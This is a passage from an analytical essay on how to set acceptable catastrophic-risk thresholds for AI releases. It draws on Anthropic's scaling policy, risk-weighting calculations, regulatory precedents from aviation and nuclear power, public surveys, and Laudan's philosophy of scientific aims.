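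The new policy still requires delays in two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead in developing a model that could greatly speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make such arguments about their own models, it will delay as needed to match their protections. Otherwise, it may continue on the grounds that other companies' systems make its contribution to the risk relatively small. If it relies on that argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

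Some of the criticism was about the broken promise more than the choice of baseline. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, an Anthropic employee writes that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. A critic replies in the comments that Anthropic staff had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

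The argument about overall risk combines a value premise with a prediction that the world would be less safe if one company paused alone. The prediction is a means-end claim of the kind Laudan wanted people to test, but it is hard to test because nobody can observe what rivals would have done if the company had chosen differently. It may also be partly self-fulfilling, since each company that expects the others to continue has a reason to continue too. Anthropic defines its marginal risk analysis by reference to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but whether those risks are unavoidable depends in part on what companies like Anthropic do.

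Later events provide a little evidence. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. But he also wants to slow down. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company stopped the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next model by six weeks to improve its staffing and technical protections. Anthropic can therefore delay its work on its own, at least briefly. It is still unknown whether the delay reduces the overall risk. A delay of a few weeks is also very different from an indefinite pause.

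The value premise is that Anthropic should judge its conduct by the overall risk. Someone who accepts this should support the new policy if the prediction is right and oppose it otherwise. Someone who thinks no company may expose people to an unacceptable risk, whatever its rivals do, should prefer the old pledge in either case.

### Agreeing on the verdict

Amodei also objects to treating the probability of an AI disaster as fixed, because developers can lower it by building their systems more carefully. This suggests the best reply to the argument from contested ends. People who will never agree about how much risk to accept may still agree about a particular release, if developers can make it safe enough.

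The two managers reached opposite verdicts at a risk of 5 in 100,000. If new safeguards cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 without reducing the benefits, the release would cause 10 expected deaths a year instead of 50. Its benefits would then outweigh the harm whenever 10w is less than 200, so everyone whose disaster weight is below 20 should accept it. That includes both managers, whose weights are 1 and 10. A person who ignores benefits and insists only that no release add a risk of more than 1 in 100,000 should accept it too.

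This agreement didn't require anyone to change their values. It rests on a hypothetical imperative whose condition is very easy to meet: "If you want to prevent deaths, and your disaster weight is below 20, release the system with these safeguards rather than withhold it." Evidence can support that rule, which applies equally to everyone who meets the condition. Laudan's proposal works much better here than it did when the managers disagreed, because the same fact can be relevant to many different ends.

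People can also agree to reject a system. In the simple version of Jones's model, people with different values of γ accept total risks ranging from 2% to 33% when the yearly risk is 1%. At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the 6 that Jones assigns to a year of life, so people with a γ of 1, 2 or 3 should all stop immediately.

Convergence is easiest when a safeguard removes a lot of risk at little cost. Safeguards usually do have a cost, however, and then people who agree that a system needs some protection can disagree about how much. In the earlier example, filters cut the risk to 1 in 100,000 but reduced the deaths prevented from 200 to 190. Suppose that the company could also use strict filters, which cut the risk to 0.2 in 100,000 and reduce the deaths prevented to 150. We can score each option by subtracting the weighted expected deaths from the deaths it prevents:

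| Disaster weight | Withhold | Release without filters | Release with ordinary filters | Release with strict filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 150 | **180** | 148 |
| 10 | 0 | −300 | 90 | **130** |
| 50 | 0 | −2,300 | −310 | **50** |
| 100 | **0** | −4,800 | −810 | −50 |

The managers, with weights of 1 and 10, now agree that the company should release the system with filters, but she prefers the ordinary filters and he prefers the strict ones. They disagree less than before and have room to compromise, because both would rather release the system with either kind of filter than withhold it. A person with a weight of 50 would accept a release only with the strict filters, and a person with a weight of 100 would accept none of these releases.

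Lowering the risk will eventually satisfy anyone who gives it a finite weight, as long as the benefits don't disappear first. Someone who thinks that nobody may add any risk of mass death without the consent of the people exposed to it will object to the release at 1 in 100,000 for the same reason as at 5 in 100,000. A person who objects because the medicines go only to rich countries may not care much about filters either, though the company could win her over by changing who gets the medicines.

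People can still disagree about baselines. If ten companies each add a risk of 1 in 100,000, a person who looks at single releases may accept all ten, while a person who looks at the total sees an increase of 10 in 100,000. Agreement also requires everyone to believe that the safeguards work. The managers agreed because they knew the risk had fallen to 1 in 100,000, but with a real system they would have only an estimate.

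Such an agreement applies only to the case that produced it. Suppose the company's next system has the same risk of 1 in 100,000 but would prevent only 40 deaths a year. Its benefits outweigh the harm only for people with a disaster weight below 4, so the managers disagree again.

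## Can people's choices and opinions show how much risk is acceptable?

The two managers might try to settle their disagreement by finding out how other people weigh such risks. Suppose researchers showed that nearly everyone treats a death in a disaster as ten times as bad as a death from an ordinary illness. The colleague could then say that the evidence supported his weighting, and the value premise would have become something researchers could measure.

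Regulators have long relied on this kind of evidence. Koessler and colleagues find that regulators mostly choose an acceptable level of risk by looking at the risks people already take, copying the limits of other industries, or comparing costs with benefits.

### Risks that people already take

People who drive to work know that some drivers die, and they seem to accept the danger in order to get there. Economists call preferences that people show through their choices "revealed preferences." A regulator can turn them into a limit by dividing the yearly deaths from an activity by the number of people who take part, then applying the result to a new activity with similar benefits.

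In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer acceptable levels of risk from people's choices. He assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of established technologies. For activities such as skiing, smoking and flying, he compared the number of deaths per hour of exposure with the dollar value of the benefits. People seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones with the same benefit. The accepted risk also rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity that was twice as beneficial could be about eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

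We can use Starr's ratio to calculate a limit for AI. If people accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from something they choose to do, they should accept only 1 in 10 million from something equally beneficial that others impose on them. Most victims of a biological attack would never have agreed to the AI release that made it possible, so the second figure applies. For 8 billion people, that is 800 expected deaths a year.

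That calculation depends on Starr's curves, and Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen got very different ones when they reworked his data in 1975. It also depends on his assumption that the existing balance is acceptable. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues tested that assumption by asking people directly, a method known as expressed preferences. The 76 participants, members of a civic organisation in Oregon and their spouses, considered 30 activities and technologies, including vaccination and nuclear power. For each one, they could say that the present risk was acceptable, or say how many times safer it should be or how many times riskier it could be.

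The respondents generally thought that present risks were too high. They agreed with Starr that people should tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities and less from involuntary ones, but did not think society had achieved this. Seventy-six people from one part of Oregon can't represent a whole society, but their answers show that a person can take a risk without approving of it. A woman who drives to work every day may prefer driving to losing her job and still think the roads should be much safer.

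### The price of a small risk

Analysts need to express costs and benefits in the same units to compare them. They usually choose money, which requires them to put a price on changes in people's chances of dying.

Suppose a worker would pay at most $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year. If 10,000 such workers each paid this amount, they would spend $10 million and prevent one death on average. Economists call this the value of a statistical life. If x is the payment and Δp is the reduction in risk, then

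V = x/Δp = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10,000,000.

Analysts often estimate x from wages, by looking at how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs than for similar safe ones. They can then calculate a threshold for a release much as before, with the benefits B now measured in dollars and N standing for the number of deaths in a disaster:

p* = B/(NV).

A disaster that kills a million people would cost $10 trillion at this price. If a system's benefits are worth $1 billion a year, p* is therefore 1 in 10,000 a year.

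But how much people will pay depends on how much money they have. Poorer workers might pay only $100 to remove the same risk, which gives a value of $1 million per life. If they were in danger, p* would rise to 1 in 1,000, and the company could expose them to ten times as much risk. Government analysts commonly avoid this result by using one average figure for everybody. They do so because they believe lives count equally, which is a good reason but doesn't come from data about wages.

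The price of a small risk also tells us little about large ones. Nobody would accept $10 million in return for certain death, and hardly anybody could pay $10 million to avoid it. We can see how quickly the calculation breaks down with Jones's figures for an average American, who consumes $40,000 a year and values a year of life at about six times that. Let c be her consumption as a multiple of today's, and suppose that her utility in each year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is Jones's function with γ at 2. Today this comes to 6, and if she dies it is 0. To remove an immediate risk of death p, she would give up a share x of her consumption for the rest of her life, where

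7 − 1/(1 − x) = 6(1 − p).

Similarly, the smallest increase y that would persuade her to take on the risk is the solution to (1 − p)(7 − 1/(1 + y)) = 6. The results, in dollars a year, are:

| Risk of death | Price if we scale up from small risks | Most she would pay to remove it | Least she would take to accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $24 | $24 | $24 |
| 1% | $2,400 | $2,264 | $2,581 |
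| 10% | $24,000 | $15,000 | $80,000 |
| 50% | $120,000 | $30,000 | No sum is enough |

For small risks the three prices are nearly the same, so analysts can ignore the differences. At a 10% risk, she would need more than five times as much money to accept the risk as she would pay to remove it. Which price should count depends on whether she has a right to be safe or a company has a right to release its system, and her behaviour doesn't show which. In the first case the company should have to buy her agreement, and in the second she has to pay the company not to release it.

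The bottom rows of the table also come from an assumed utility function, because economists have few chances to observe people accepting a 50% chance of death for money. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a different model to calculate that a planner acting for all of society would give up at least 70% of each year's consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. The average American in the table would give up 37.5% to remove the same risk to herself, though neither figure describes a choice anyone has made.

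Even a reliable price for large personal risks would not show how much people would pay to protect their families, friends and towns all at once. A worker who accepts higher wages for a dangerous job is thinking about her own death in a world where everyone else survives. If 10,000 people each have a separate 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, about one of them will die. If there is instead a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will all die together, each person's risk is the same, and so is the price that analysts would infer from wages. People who are especially averse to disasters would pay more to prevent the second risk, but the wage data would not reveal this.

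### Limits from aviation and nuclear power

American aviation rules say that any type of failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. European guidance on the same standard explains where the figure comes from. Past records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators thought new aircraft should do no worse, which gave a limit of one such accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in the guidance's word, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the limit equally among them, which gave one in a billion hours for each.

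The records are evidence, but the decision to require new aircraft to be at least as safe as old ones is a value judgment. Regulators could instead have demanded aircraft ten times as safe.

The UK nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues cite the British safety authorities as an example of regulators who reviewed the risks people take in common activities such as driving. At the time, about 1 in 10,000 people in Britain died on the roads each year.

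When a risk falls between the two limits, an operator has to keep reducing it until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that the regulator relies more on this principle than on the numbers, and judges each plant individually. So even in an industry with decades of experience, the published limits leave a lot to judgement.

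Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from somebody else. Koessler and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many of them use the same individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence for that figure than if each had studied the question independently, because many of them may be relying on one regulator's reasons.

They agree much less about large accidents. In a survey of hazardous industries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million, in British rules for transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Part of this gap may be reasonable, since a limit for a single tunnel should be lower than one for many shipments. But Behrens and Özcan also find that limits differ for the same kind of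 accident in the same industry. The United States accepts damage to a reactor's core up to once in 10,000 reactor-years and France up to once in 100,000, so a company that wants to copy the nuclear industry must choose which country's limit to use.

Several things would have to be true before a limit from one of these industries could tell us what to accept from AI:

- The unit has to mean the same thing. If people used AI systems for a billion hours a day, a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would permit one every day. A crash also kills at most the people on board and some on the ground, whereas a failure of an AI system could affect far more people.
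- The number of people at risk has to be similar. Only people near a nuclear plant face a substantial risk from it. If a company exposed all 8 billion people to the British upper limit of 1 in 10,000, it would cause 800,000 expected deaths a year.
- The benefits have to be comparable. The US nuclear regulator compared nuclear plants with coal plants, which also generate electricity. Koessler and colleagues doubt that any industry offers benefits comparable to those of AI, and think cost-benefit analysis may therefore be necessary.
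- The people at risk have to be in a similar position. Passengers choose to fly and get something for it, but many people whom an AI-enabled attack might kill would get nothing from the system.
- The original limit has to be a good one.

We shouldn't take the last condition for granted. As Behrens and Özcan point out, several industries introduced limits only after an accident drew attention. The United States had no safety guidelines for federally owned dams until 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho failed. The lack of guidelines before the failure seems more likely to mean that few Americans had thought about the danger than that they accepted it.

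### Asking people about AI

Since existing limits are hard to transfer, some researchers have asked people directly how much risk from AI they would accept. One of them, Noetel (2026), describes a 2025 survey of 933 Australians in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*. In the survey, 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Most (80%) favoured delaying the development of advanced AI by ten years if that would reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and adding 20 years to people's lives.

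These answers suggest that many Australians are cautious, but they do not establish a limit. A 1% risk is 300,000 times as large as a 1 in 30 million risk. If 94% wanted aviation-level safety and only half refused the 1% risk, then at least 44% of the sample wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% risk. A regulator could cite these people in support of either limit. They may not be contradicting themselves, since the question about aviation mentioned no benefits and some may have been thinking of inspections and licences rather than a number.

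For *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues surveyed 111 American national security professionals between April and July 2026. Most had worked in government. They were asked for the highest risk of catastrophe that society should tolerate in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35% of respondents, put the limit below 1%, while 26% put it at 5% or more, including 12% who put it at 20% or more. Another 24% were too uncertain to name a limit.

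The respondents came from professional networks and personal recommendations, so they do not represent their own profession, let alone the public. The answer "below 1%" also covers both a limit of 1 in 100,000 and a limit of 0.9%, which comes to 90,000 expected deaths for a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. Respondents who gave this answer could therefore disagree about almost every release discussed so far.

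Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also compared each person's limit with that person's own estimate of the chance that AI will cause such a catastrophe by 2050. They report that 61% put the risk at or above their limit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, repeats this figure without explaining that it covers only the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions. The 61% also includes 16% who chose the same range for the risk and the limit. Someone who chose "1% to 5%" for both might put the risk at 2% and the limit at 4%. That leaves 45% of the 56 who clearly put the risk above their limit.

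The Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a larger American survey, which polled 2,000 adults in September and October 2025 but did not ask them for a number. On AI that far exceeds human abilities, 64% said either that nobody should ever develop it or that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and also supported the survey of national security professionals. This is a reason to look carefully at how the questions were worded, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

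### From "people accept this" to "this is acceptable"

Even if better surveys removed these difficulties and showed that most people accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a disaster, a company could not conclude from this alone that the risk is acceptable. "Accepted" describes what people think or do, while "acceptable" means that it would be all right to expose them to the risk. The company would also need a premise such as "A company may impose any risk that most people accept."

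That premise is doubtful when people do not know what they are accepting. In the Future of Life Institute survey, 79% of those who knew most about what current AI can do considered possible extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who knew least. Learning more may make people more worried, although the groups also differed in age and education. But people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were among the most likely to support unrestricted development, at 46%. A regulator who wants to follow informed opinion will therefore get different advice depending on whether she tests people's knowledge or asks them to rate it themselves.

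People may also have had no real choice. A family that lives next to a chemical plant because the rent is low has accepted the danger only in the sense that its other options were worse. Hundreds of millions of people use AI systems, but even a free choice to use them doesn't show that someone accepts the risks. If one user stopped, her chance of dying in an AI-enabled attack would stay almost the same. Her choice can reveal a preference only about things it affects, such as how long it takes her to write a letter.

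The wording of a question matters too. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 46% of Australians think the risks of AI outweigh its benefits, while 80% of people in Noetel's survey would delay advanced AI by ten years. People can answer these two questions differently without contradicting themselves, so neither answer should be treated as the public's limit on risk.

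If a person's answer changes when only the question's wording changes, researchers can't ask her again to find out which answer is correct. They can look for wording she understands better or give her time to think, but they still have to judge which answer deserves more weight.

People will disagree even if the question is perfectly worded. Suppose a survey asks five people for the highest yearly chance of a disaster they would accept. Two say 1 in 100,000, and the others say 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. All five would accept a limit of 1 in 100,000. Three would accept the middle answer, 1 in 10,000. The average is about 1 in 450, mainly because one person would accept 1 in 100. The regulator can't tell from the survey which of these limits it should adopt.

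Finally, surveys leave out most of the people at risk. A disaster that began with an AI system could kill people in any country, and Australians are about one in 300 of the world's people. Researchers can survey more countries, but they can't ask people who haven't been born yet, and young children can't give a considered answer.

### Consent as a reason

A defender of surveys might reply that people's preferences are moral reasons, not merely data. If a patient refuses an operation, her refusal makes it wrong for her doctor to perform it, even if it would help her. Similarly, people's objections to a risk may be part of what makes it unacceptable, so researchers who discover those objections have learned something about what companies ought to do.

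This seems right, since a company that exposes people to a danger they have refused wrongs them in a way it would not wrong willing volunteers. But the reply depends on the assumption that people's consent or preferences ought to count, and the survey did not show that they should. Even if researchers proved that 80% of people object to a release, someone who cares only about the number of deaths could accept that finding and still recommend the release.

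Most people do think that consent and preferences matter, so it may seem pedantic to insist on the premise. It becomes important when the two conflict. If 80% of people are willing to accept a risk, their preferences favour the release. Yet the other 20% have not consented, and the majority can't consent for them in the way that each patient consents to her own operation. A rule that follows preferences permits the release, while a rule that requires each person's consent forbids it. (Voting is one way to decide for everybody, but it needs a justification of its own.)

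The same conflict arises when the majority is cautious. The Australians who supported a ten-year delay were also choosing for sick people who might die during those years without treatments that AI would have provided. Some of them would accept a 5% risk of catastrophe. A supporter of the delay has to explain why the majority's preference should override those patients' preference.

Koessler and colleagues observe that any way of deciding which risks are acceptable may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which people rarely make explicit. They think numerical thresholds fit best with the principle of promoting general welfare, but regulators can build other principles into them. For instance, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits on risks to schools, hospitals and prisons. Someone who set those limits by asking what the average adult accepts would probably have missed the reason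 to give children, patients and prisoners more protection.

Once someone grants that preferences count, and specifies whose and how, surveys can do what Laudan wanted evidence to do. For example, researchers could test the hypothetical imperative "If you want a limit that at least two thirds of informed adults in this country would accept, do not go above 1 in 100,000." If a company's managers say they will impose only risks that the public accepts, and then release a system with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Noetel's survey is evidence that they have broken their own rule.

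Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of whether the public would accept AI for legal tasks, asked respondents to explain the trade-offs behind their ratings. Others can then judge whether those reasons are sound, which they can't do with ratings alone. If a person opposes a release because she believes it would add a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster, and the true figure is 1 in 100,000, others can show her the evidence and she may change her mind. If she opposes it because nobody asked the people at risk, the managers have to consider whether she is right, and it doesn't matter much how many others agree with her.

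## Can evidence show that an end is mistaken?

A manager who wants the fewest deaths in total and a critic who wants no company to endanger people who never agreed to it can disagree even if both have their facts straight. Laudan argued that in science, someone in such a disagreement over aims can be wrong. In a passage that Cíntora quotes, he wrote that people can choose rationally between rival sets of aims "in a sufficiently large range of cases", though not always.

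Laudan needed evidence to be able to show that some aims are mistaken. On his analysis a rule of method depends on an aim, so a person who may pick any aim can defend any rule. Cíntora (1999), in *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims*, imagines a creationist who says that science should look for explanations that agree with a literal reading of the Torah. Given that aim, she has good reason to reject geology and the theory of evolution. A developer could defend any safety threshold in the same way, by adopting an aim that the threshold serves.

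### Theories, methods and aims

Laudan thought that earlier philosophers had pictured science as a hierarchy. In this picture, scientists who disagree about facts appeal to shared methods, and those who disagree about methods appeal to shared aims, but those who disagree about aims have nothing higher to appeal to. Sankey explains that Laudan found this picture behind the work of both philosophers who expected scientists to agree and those, such as Thomas Kuhn, who emphasised how deeply scientists disagree.

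Laudan replaced the hierarchy with a model he called reticulated, or netlike. Aims still justify methods, and methods still justify theories, but a new theory may also show that a method is unreliable, or that no available method could achieve a certain aim. Scientists hold one or two of the three fixed while they examine the rest.

*Epistemic Values in Science* (Iranzo 1995) retells two of Laudan's historical examples. In the first, followers of Descartes wanted physics to be intelligible, and they objected to Newton's theory because it let bodies act on each other at a distance. By the 1740s they still could not show convincingly that pushing by contact was any easier to understand, and no available theory had got rid of every suspicious notion. Laudan thinks it was then reasonable to drop intelligibility as an aim. In the second, eighteenth-century scientists officially wanted theories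 without unobservable entities, but some kept proposing such entities. John Herschel and William Whewell later pointed out that the official aim conflicted with the theories scientists actually preferred, and they defended the unobservable entities.

Both episodes illustrate a test that Iranzo calls coherence, which an aim fails if it conflicts with current theories and practice. He distinguishes it from Laudan's other test, realizability, which an aim fails if nobody can achieve it. Even if every available theory fails to achieve an aim, that alone does not show that the aim is unrealizable. Iranzo treats a failure of coherence as only a warning, because scientists can change their theories and keep the aim.

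Similarly, suppose an AI developer states that it accepts no added risk of mass death, but it has released six systems that, by its own estimates, each added a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Its record shows that it has been acting on a different end from the one it states, but not which of the two is mistaken. The developer could resolve the conflict either by announcing a limit of 1 in 100,000 or by withdrawing the six systems.

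According to the abstract of *Epistemic Values in Science*, the test of coherence may justify changes of aim only after scientists have made them. That would be a serious weakness in a test for safety thresholds, because a developer that loosened its limit after every breach would always pass. Laudan seems to have lost interest in this test, since Freedman finds almost no trace of it in Laudan's later writings, where he relies on realizability.

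### The aim of zero risk

People who fear AI sometimes say that the only acceptable level of risk is zero. Laudan meant his tests for cognitive aims, such as accurate prediction, not for ends like this one. But if it is irrational for a scientist to pursue an aim that nobody can achieve, it is hard to see why it would be rational for a regulator to do so. Cíntora makes this argument against confining the tests to science.

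Laudan distinguished three ways in which an aim can be utopian, his word for unrealizable. An aim is demonstrably utopian if logic or the laws of nature rule it out. His example is infallible knowledge, which is impossible because a physical law covers unlimited cases and people can check only some of them. A world in which nobody could ever carry out a biological attack also seems demonstrably utopian, or very nearly so. Dangerous pathogens exist in nature, and people could misuse them before any AI system could help, so no threshold for AI could bring the total risk to zero.

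An aim is semantically utopian if its supporters can't say clearly what would count as achieving it. Laudan put simplicity and elegance in this group, and "completely safe" may belong there too. Iranzo thinks Laudan gave up on simplicity too quickly. Scientists who want simple theories often have clear but different aims, such as fewer kinds of entity or fewer basic principles, and we can judge each separately. "Zero risk" might likewise mean no chance of any harm, no added chance of mass death, or no danger that the developer knows about.

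Finally, an aim is epistemically utopian if it is clear but nobody could tell when they had achieved it. Laudan thought truth was such an aim. A failure rate of exactly zero is a less controversial example, because more tests without a failure lower the upper bound on the rate but never bring it to zero.

One version of zero risk passes all these tests. A developer can aim to add no risk beyond what would exist if it withheld its system. This aim is clear, the developer can achieve it by withholding the system, and it will know when it has succeeded. Evidence can show the consequences of the aim, for instance 200 deaths a year that new medicines would have prevented. Whether those consequences are too bad to accept is a separate question from whether the aim is utopian.

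American food law provides a real case. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the dose. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, and the ban came to cover residues that seemed to pose hardly any danger. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the ban and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead. Better measurement had made the old aim more demanding, and legislators changed the aim, much as Laudan's model predicts. But the chemists hadn't shown that the old aim was impossible. Congress could have kept the rule and forbidden the pesticides, but it decided that eliminating the residues wasn't worth losing the pesticides.

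### Why give up an aim that nobody can reach?

Siegel noticed a gap in Laudan's argument in 1990. Observation can establish that an aim is utopian, he wrote, but it can't establish that people ought not to pursue utopian aims. Written out, the argument against a failure rate of zero is:

1. Nobody can confirm that a system never fails.
2. Nobody ought to pursue an aim if they could not tell when they had achieved it.
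3. So nobody ought to pursue a failure rate of zero.

The first line is factual, but the second is a norm, which Laudan seems to have thought too obvious to need support. He wrote that a person who keeps a goal after deciding it is unrealizable "makes nonsense of the notion of rational action".

Freedman replies in *Laudan's Naturalistic Axiology* that Siegel and other critics misunderstand what Laudan means by naturalism. A naturalist may study norms by observation, so Laudan can look at how scientists give up aims. He reported that they regularly criticise each other's aims as unrealizable. On this defence, the second line is a norm that observers have found in science.

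However, observers may also find other norms in science. In her later paper, Freedman suggests pursuing only aims that somebody will fund, or only aims with practical uses, as possible examples. Laudan admitted that scientists have not always abandoned aims they thought unrealizable. He could treat the norm against unrealizable aims as a finding about science, but then he has to accept that it may change. If he makes it part of the meaning of "rational" instead, he is no longer arguing from evidence.

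Siegel's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that facts alone can rule out an end. The objection would matter little in practice if everyone accepted the norm, just as few people who argue about a release doubt that they should either take the necessary means to their ends or give up those ends. But many sensible people don't accept this norm. Freedman points out that we don't call people irrational for trying to end poverty or bring about world peace, even if we are sure they will fail.

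Cíntora notes that Laudan sometimes describes a utopian aim as one that no action could promote, and sometimes as one that no action could fully achieve. It may well be irrational to pursue an aim that we can't even approach, but a person who can't fully achieve an aim may still be able to get closer to it. Cíntora's example is a Soviet dissident of the 1950s who struggled for political freedom, knowing that he had practically no chance of getting it. Soviet psychiatrists considered such people insane, and on Cíntora's reading Laudan would have to call them irrational too.

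Developers can approach a failure rate of zero without believing that they will ever reach it. If a filter fails once in 1,000 tries, engineers may be able to get it down to once in 10,000. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted the goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. A road engineer can work towards that goal by putting a barrier between two lanes, even if she expects road deaths every year of her life.

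Cíntora also says that we need such ideals because we can't specify in advance how close to them is close enough. This may be true of self-knowledge, one of his examples, which people can pursue all their lives. It fits safety thresholds less well, because setting a threshold means specifying how close is close enough. A developer must either release its system or hold it back. If its only end is to get as near to zero risk as possible, it should never release anything that adds risk. If it only wants each system to be safer than the last, it might release one that is still very dangerous.

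Getting closer to zero is also not always an improvement. In the earlier comparison of filters, replacing the ordinary filters with strict ones prevented 8 expected deaths a year but obstructed medical research that would have prevented 40. The manager who counts all deaths equally therefore preferred the ordinary filters, although they leave the company further from zero. So evidence doesn't show that an ideal of zero risk is irrational, but it can show people what they would give up with each step towards it.

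### Without fixed standards

Worrall worried that if people can revise theories, methods and aims, nothing keeps all three from drifting. He argued that progress needs fixed standards, and that without them Laudan's model "collapses into relativism". He was thinking of a person who rejects the principles of present science and adds that his own may soon become the principles of science. If every standard can change, it is unclear how we could answer him.

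Laudan answered that a standard needs a justification whether or not it ever changes. In 1989 Worrall agreed that this was a real demand but thought nobody could fully meet it. He argued that each justification needs another, so eventually "we must stop arguing" and simply assert some basic principles of rationality. If admitting this was enough to make someone a relativist, he wrote, then relativists win the argument. He still thought the more serious danger came from people who deny that any standards are fixed.

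Sankey separates three challenges to Laudan in this exchange: how there can be progress when standards change, how any standard can be justified, and how to answer a sceptic who keeps asking for more reasons. He thinks evidence that some methods work better than others can meet the first two, and that declining to answer is enough to deal with the third.

I think Sankey is right about methods, but his defence compares them by how well they serve a given aim. He discusses changes of aim only in a footnote, where he says that Laudan's earlier book shows how people can judge aims rationally. The defence against relativism therefore depends on the tests of coherence and realizability. Suppose a regulator lowers its limit on added risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. If it wanted to prevent as many deaths as possible before and after the change, analysts can estimate whether the new limit serves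 that aim better. If it used to care about total deaths and now cares about consent, both aims may be clear and achievable, and the tests will not show whether the regulator has made progress.

Freedman accepts the relativism and argues that it does little harm. Members of a scientific community usually share enough standards to criticise each other's methods and aims. They can also distinguish what one member thinks is rational from what their shared standards support, so a scientist can't make an idea rational just by believing in it. But they have no overall ranking of communities whose standards conflict. Freedman thinks a naturalist should not miss this ranking much, having never expected to find a standpoint outside all communities. Jonathan Knowles, however, considers this relativism pernicious.

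Freedman's view is easier to accept for science than for safety thresholds. Two schools of physicists can work for decades with different standards, and neither has to stop the other. If one AI company allows an added risk of 1 in 1,000 and another allows 1 in 100,000, the second company's staff and customers are still exposed to the first company's systems. The two companies can't leave each other to their own standards, because a disaster caused by one would kill staff and customers of both.

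### Which ends survive?

Laudan's tests remove some ends from consideration. He also required a set of aims to be consistent, and this requirement may be the most useful one for developers, because they often state several ends without checking whether they can achieve them together. The following ends are all ones that somebody might give for a threshold:

| Stated end | What evidence could show | Result |
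|---|---|---|
| No chance that anyone ever carries out a biological attack | People could do so without AI | Impossible, though people can approach it |
| Proof that a system never fails | Clean tests leave an upper bound of 3/n | No amount of testing can provide it |
| An added risk of at most 1 in 100,000 a year, while always matching the most capable rival | Matching the rival would add 5 in 100,000 | The company must give up one of the two |
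| The fewest deaths, counting each equally | Ordinary filters achieve this | Survives |
| The fewest deaths, counting those in a disaster tenfold | Strict filters achieve this | Survives |
| No added risk to anyone who has not consented | Withholding the system achieves this | Survives |

The evidence in the upper rows rules out some ends, at least as limits that a system could meet, but it does not select one of the three that remain. Ruling out ends would settle the choice if only one survived, but here very many do. A disaster weight of 1 is as clear, consistent and achievable as a weight of 10, and so is every number in between. Iranzo draws a similar conclusion about science in the paper's abstract, calling the rejection of demonstrably utopian aims sound but very limited in scope.

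Cíntora gives an example from astronomy that closely resembles the dispute between the two managers. Two sixteenth-century astronomers value the same things but weight them differently. One cares more about conceptual simplicity and so prefers Copernicus's sun-centred system, while the other cares more about agreement with the rest of accepted physics and so prefers the old earth-centred system. Neither has an impossible aim. To show that one weighting is better, they would need a standard of importance, which would be another value that they might not share.

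Laudan also required that new aims for science let us go on counting most of its exemplary work as science, which might limit which ends we could adopt. He judged that work by its practical success at prediction and control. We could try something similar with safety by finding the most successful regulators and adopting their ends. But Cíntora objects that this kind of argument is circular. Someone might tell us to act like St Francis because just people do, after picking out the just people by their resemblance to him. Similarly, an aviation regulator that grounded nearly every flight would have very few crashes. If we don't count it as successful, we have already decided that safety isn't the only thing that matters.

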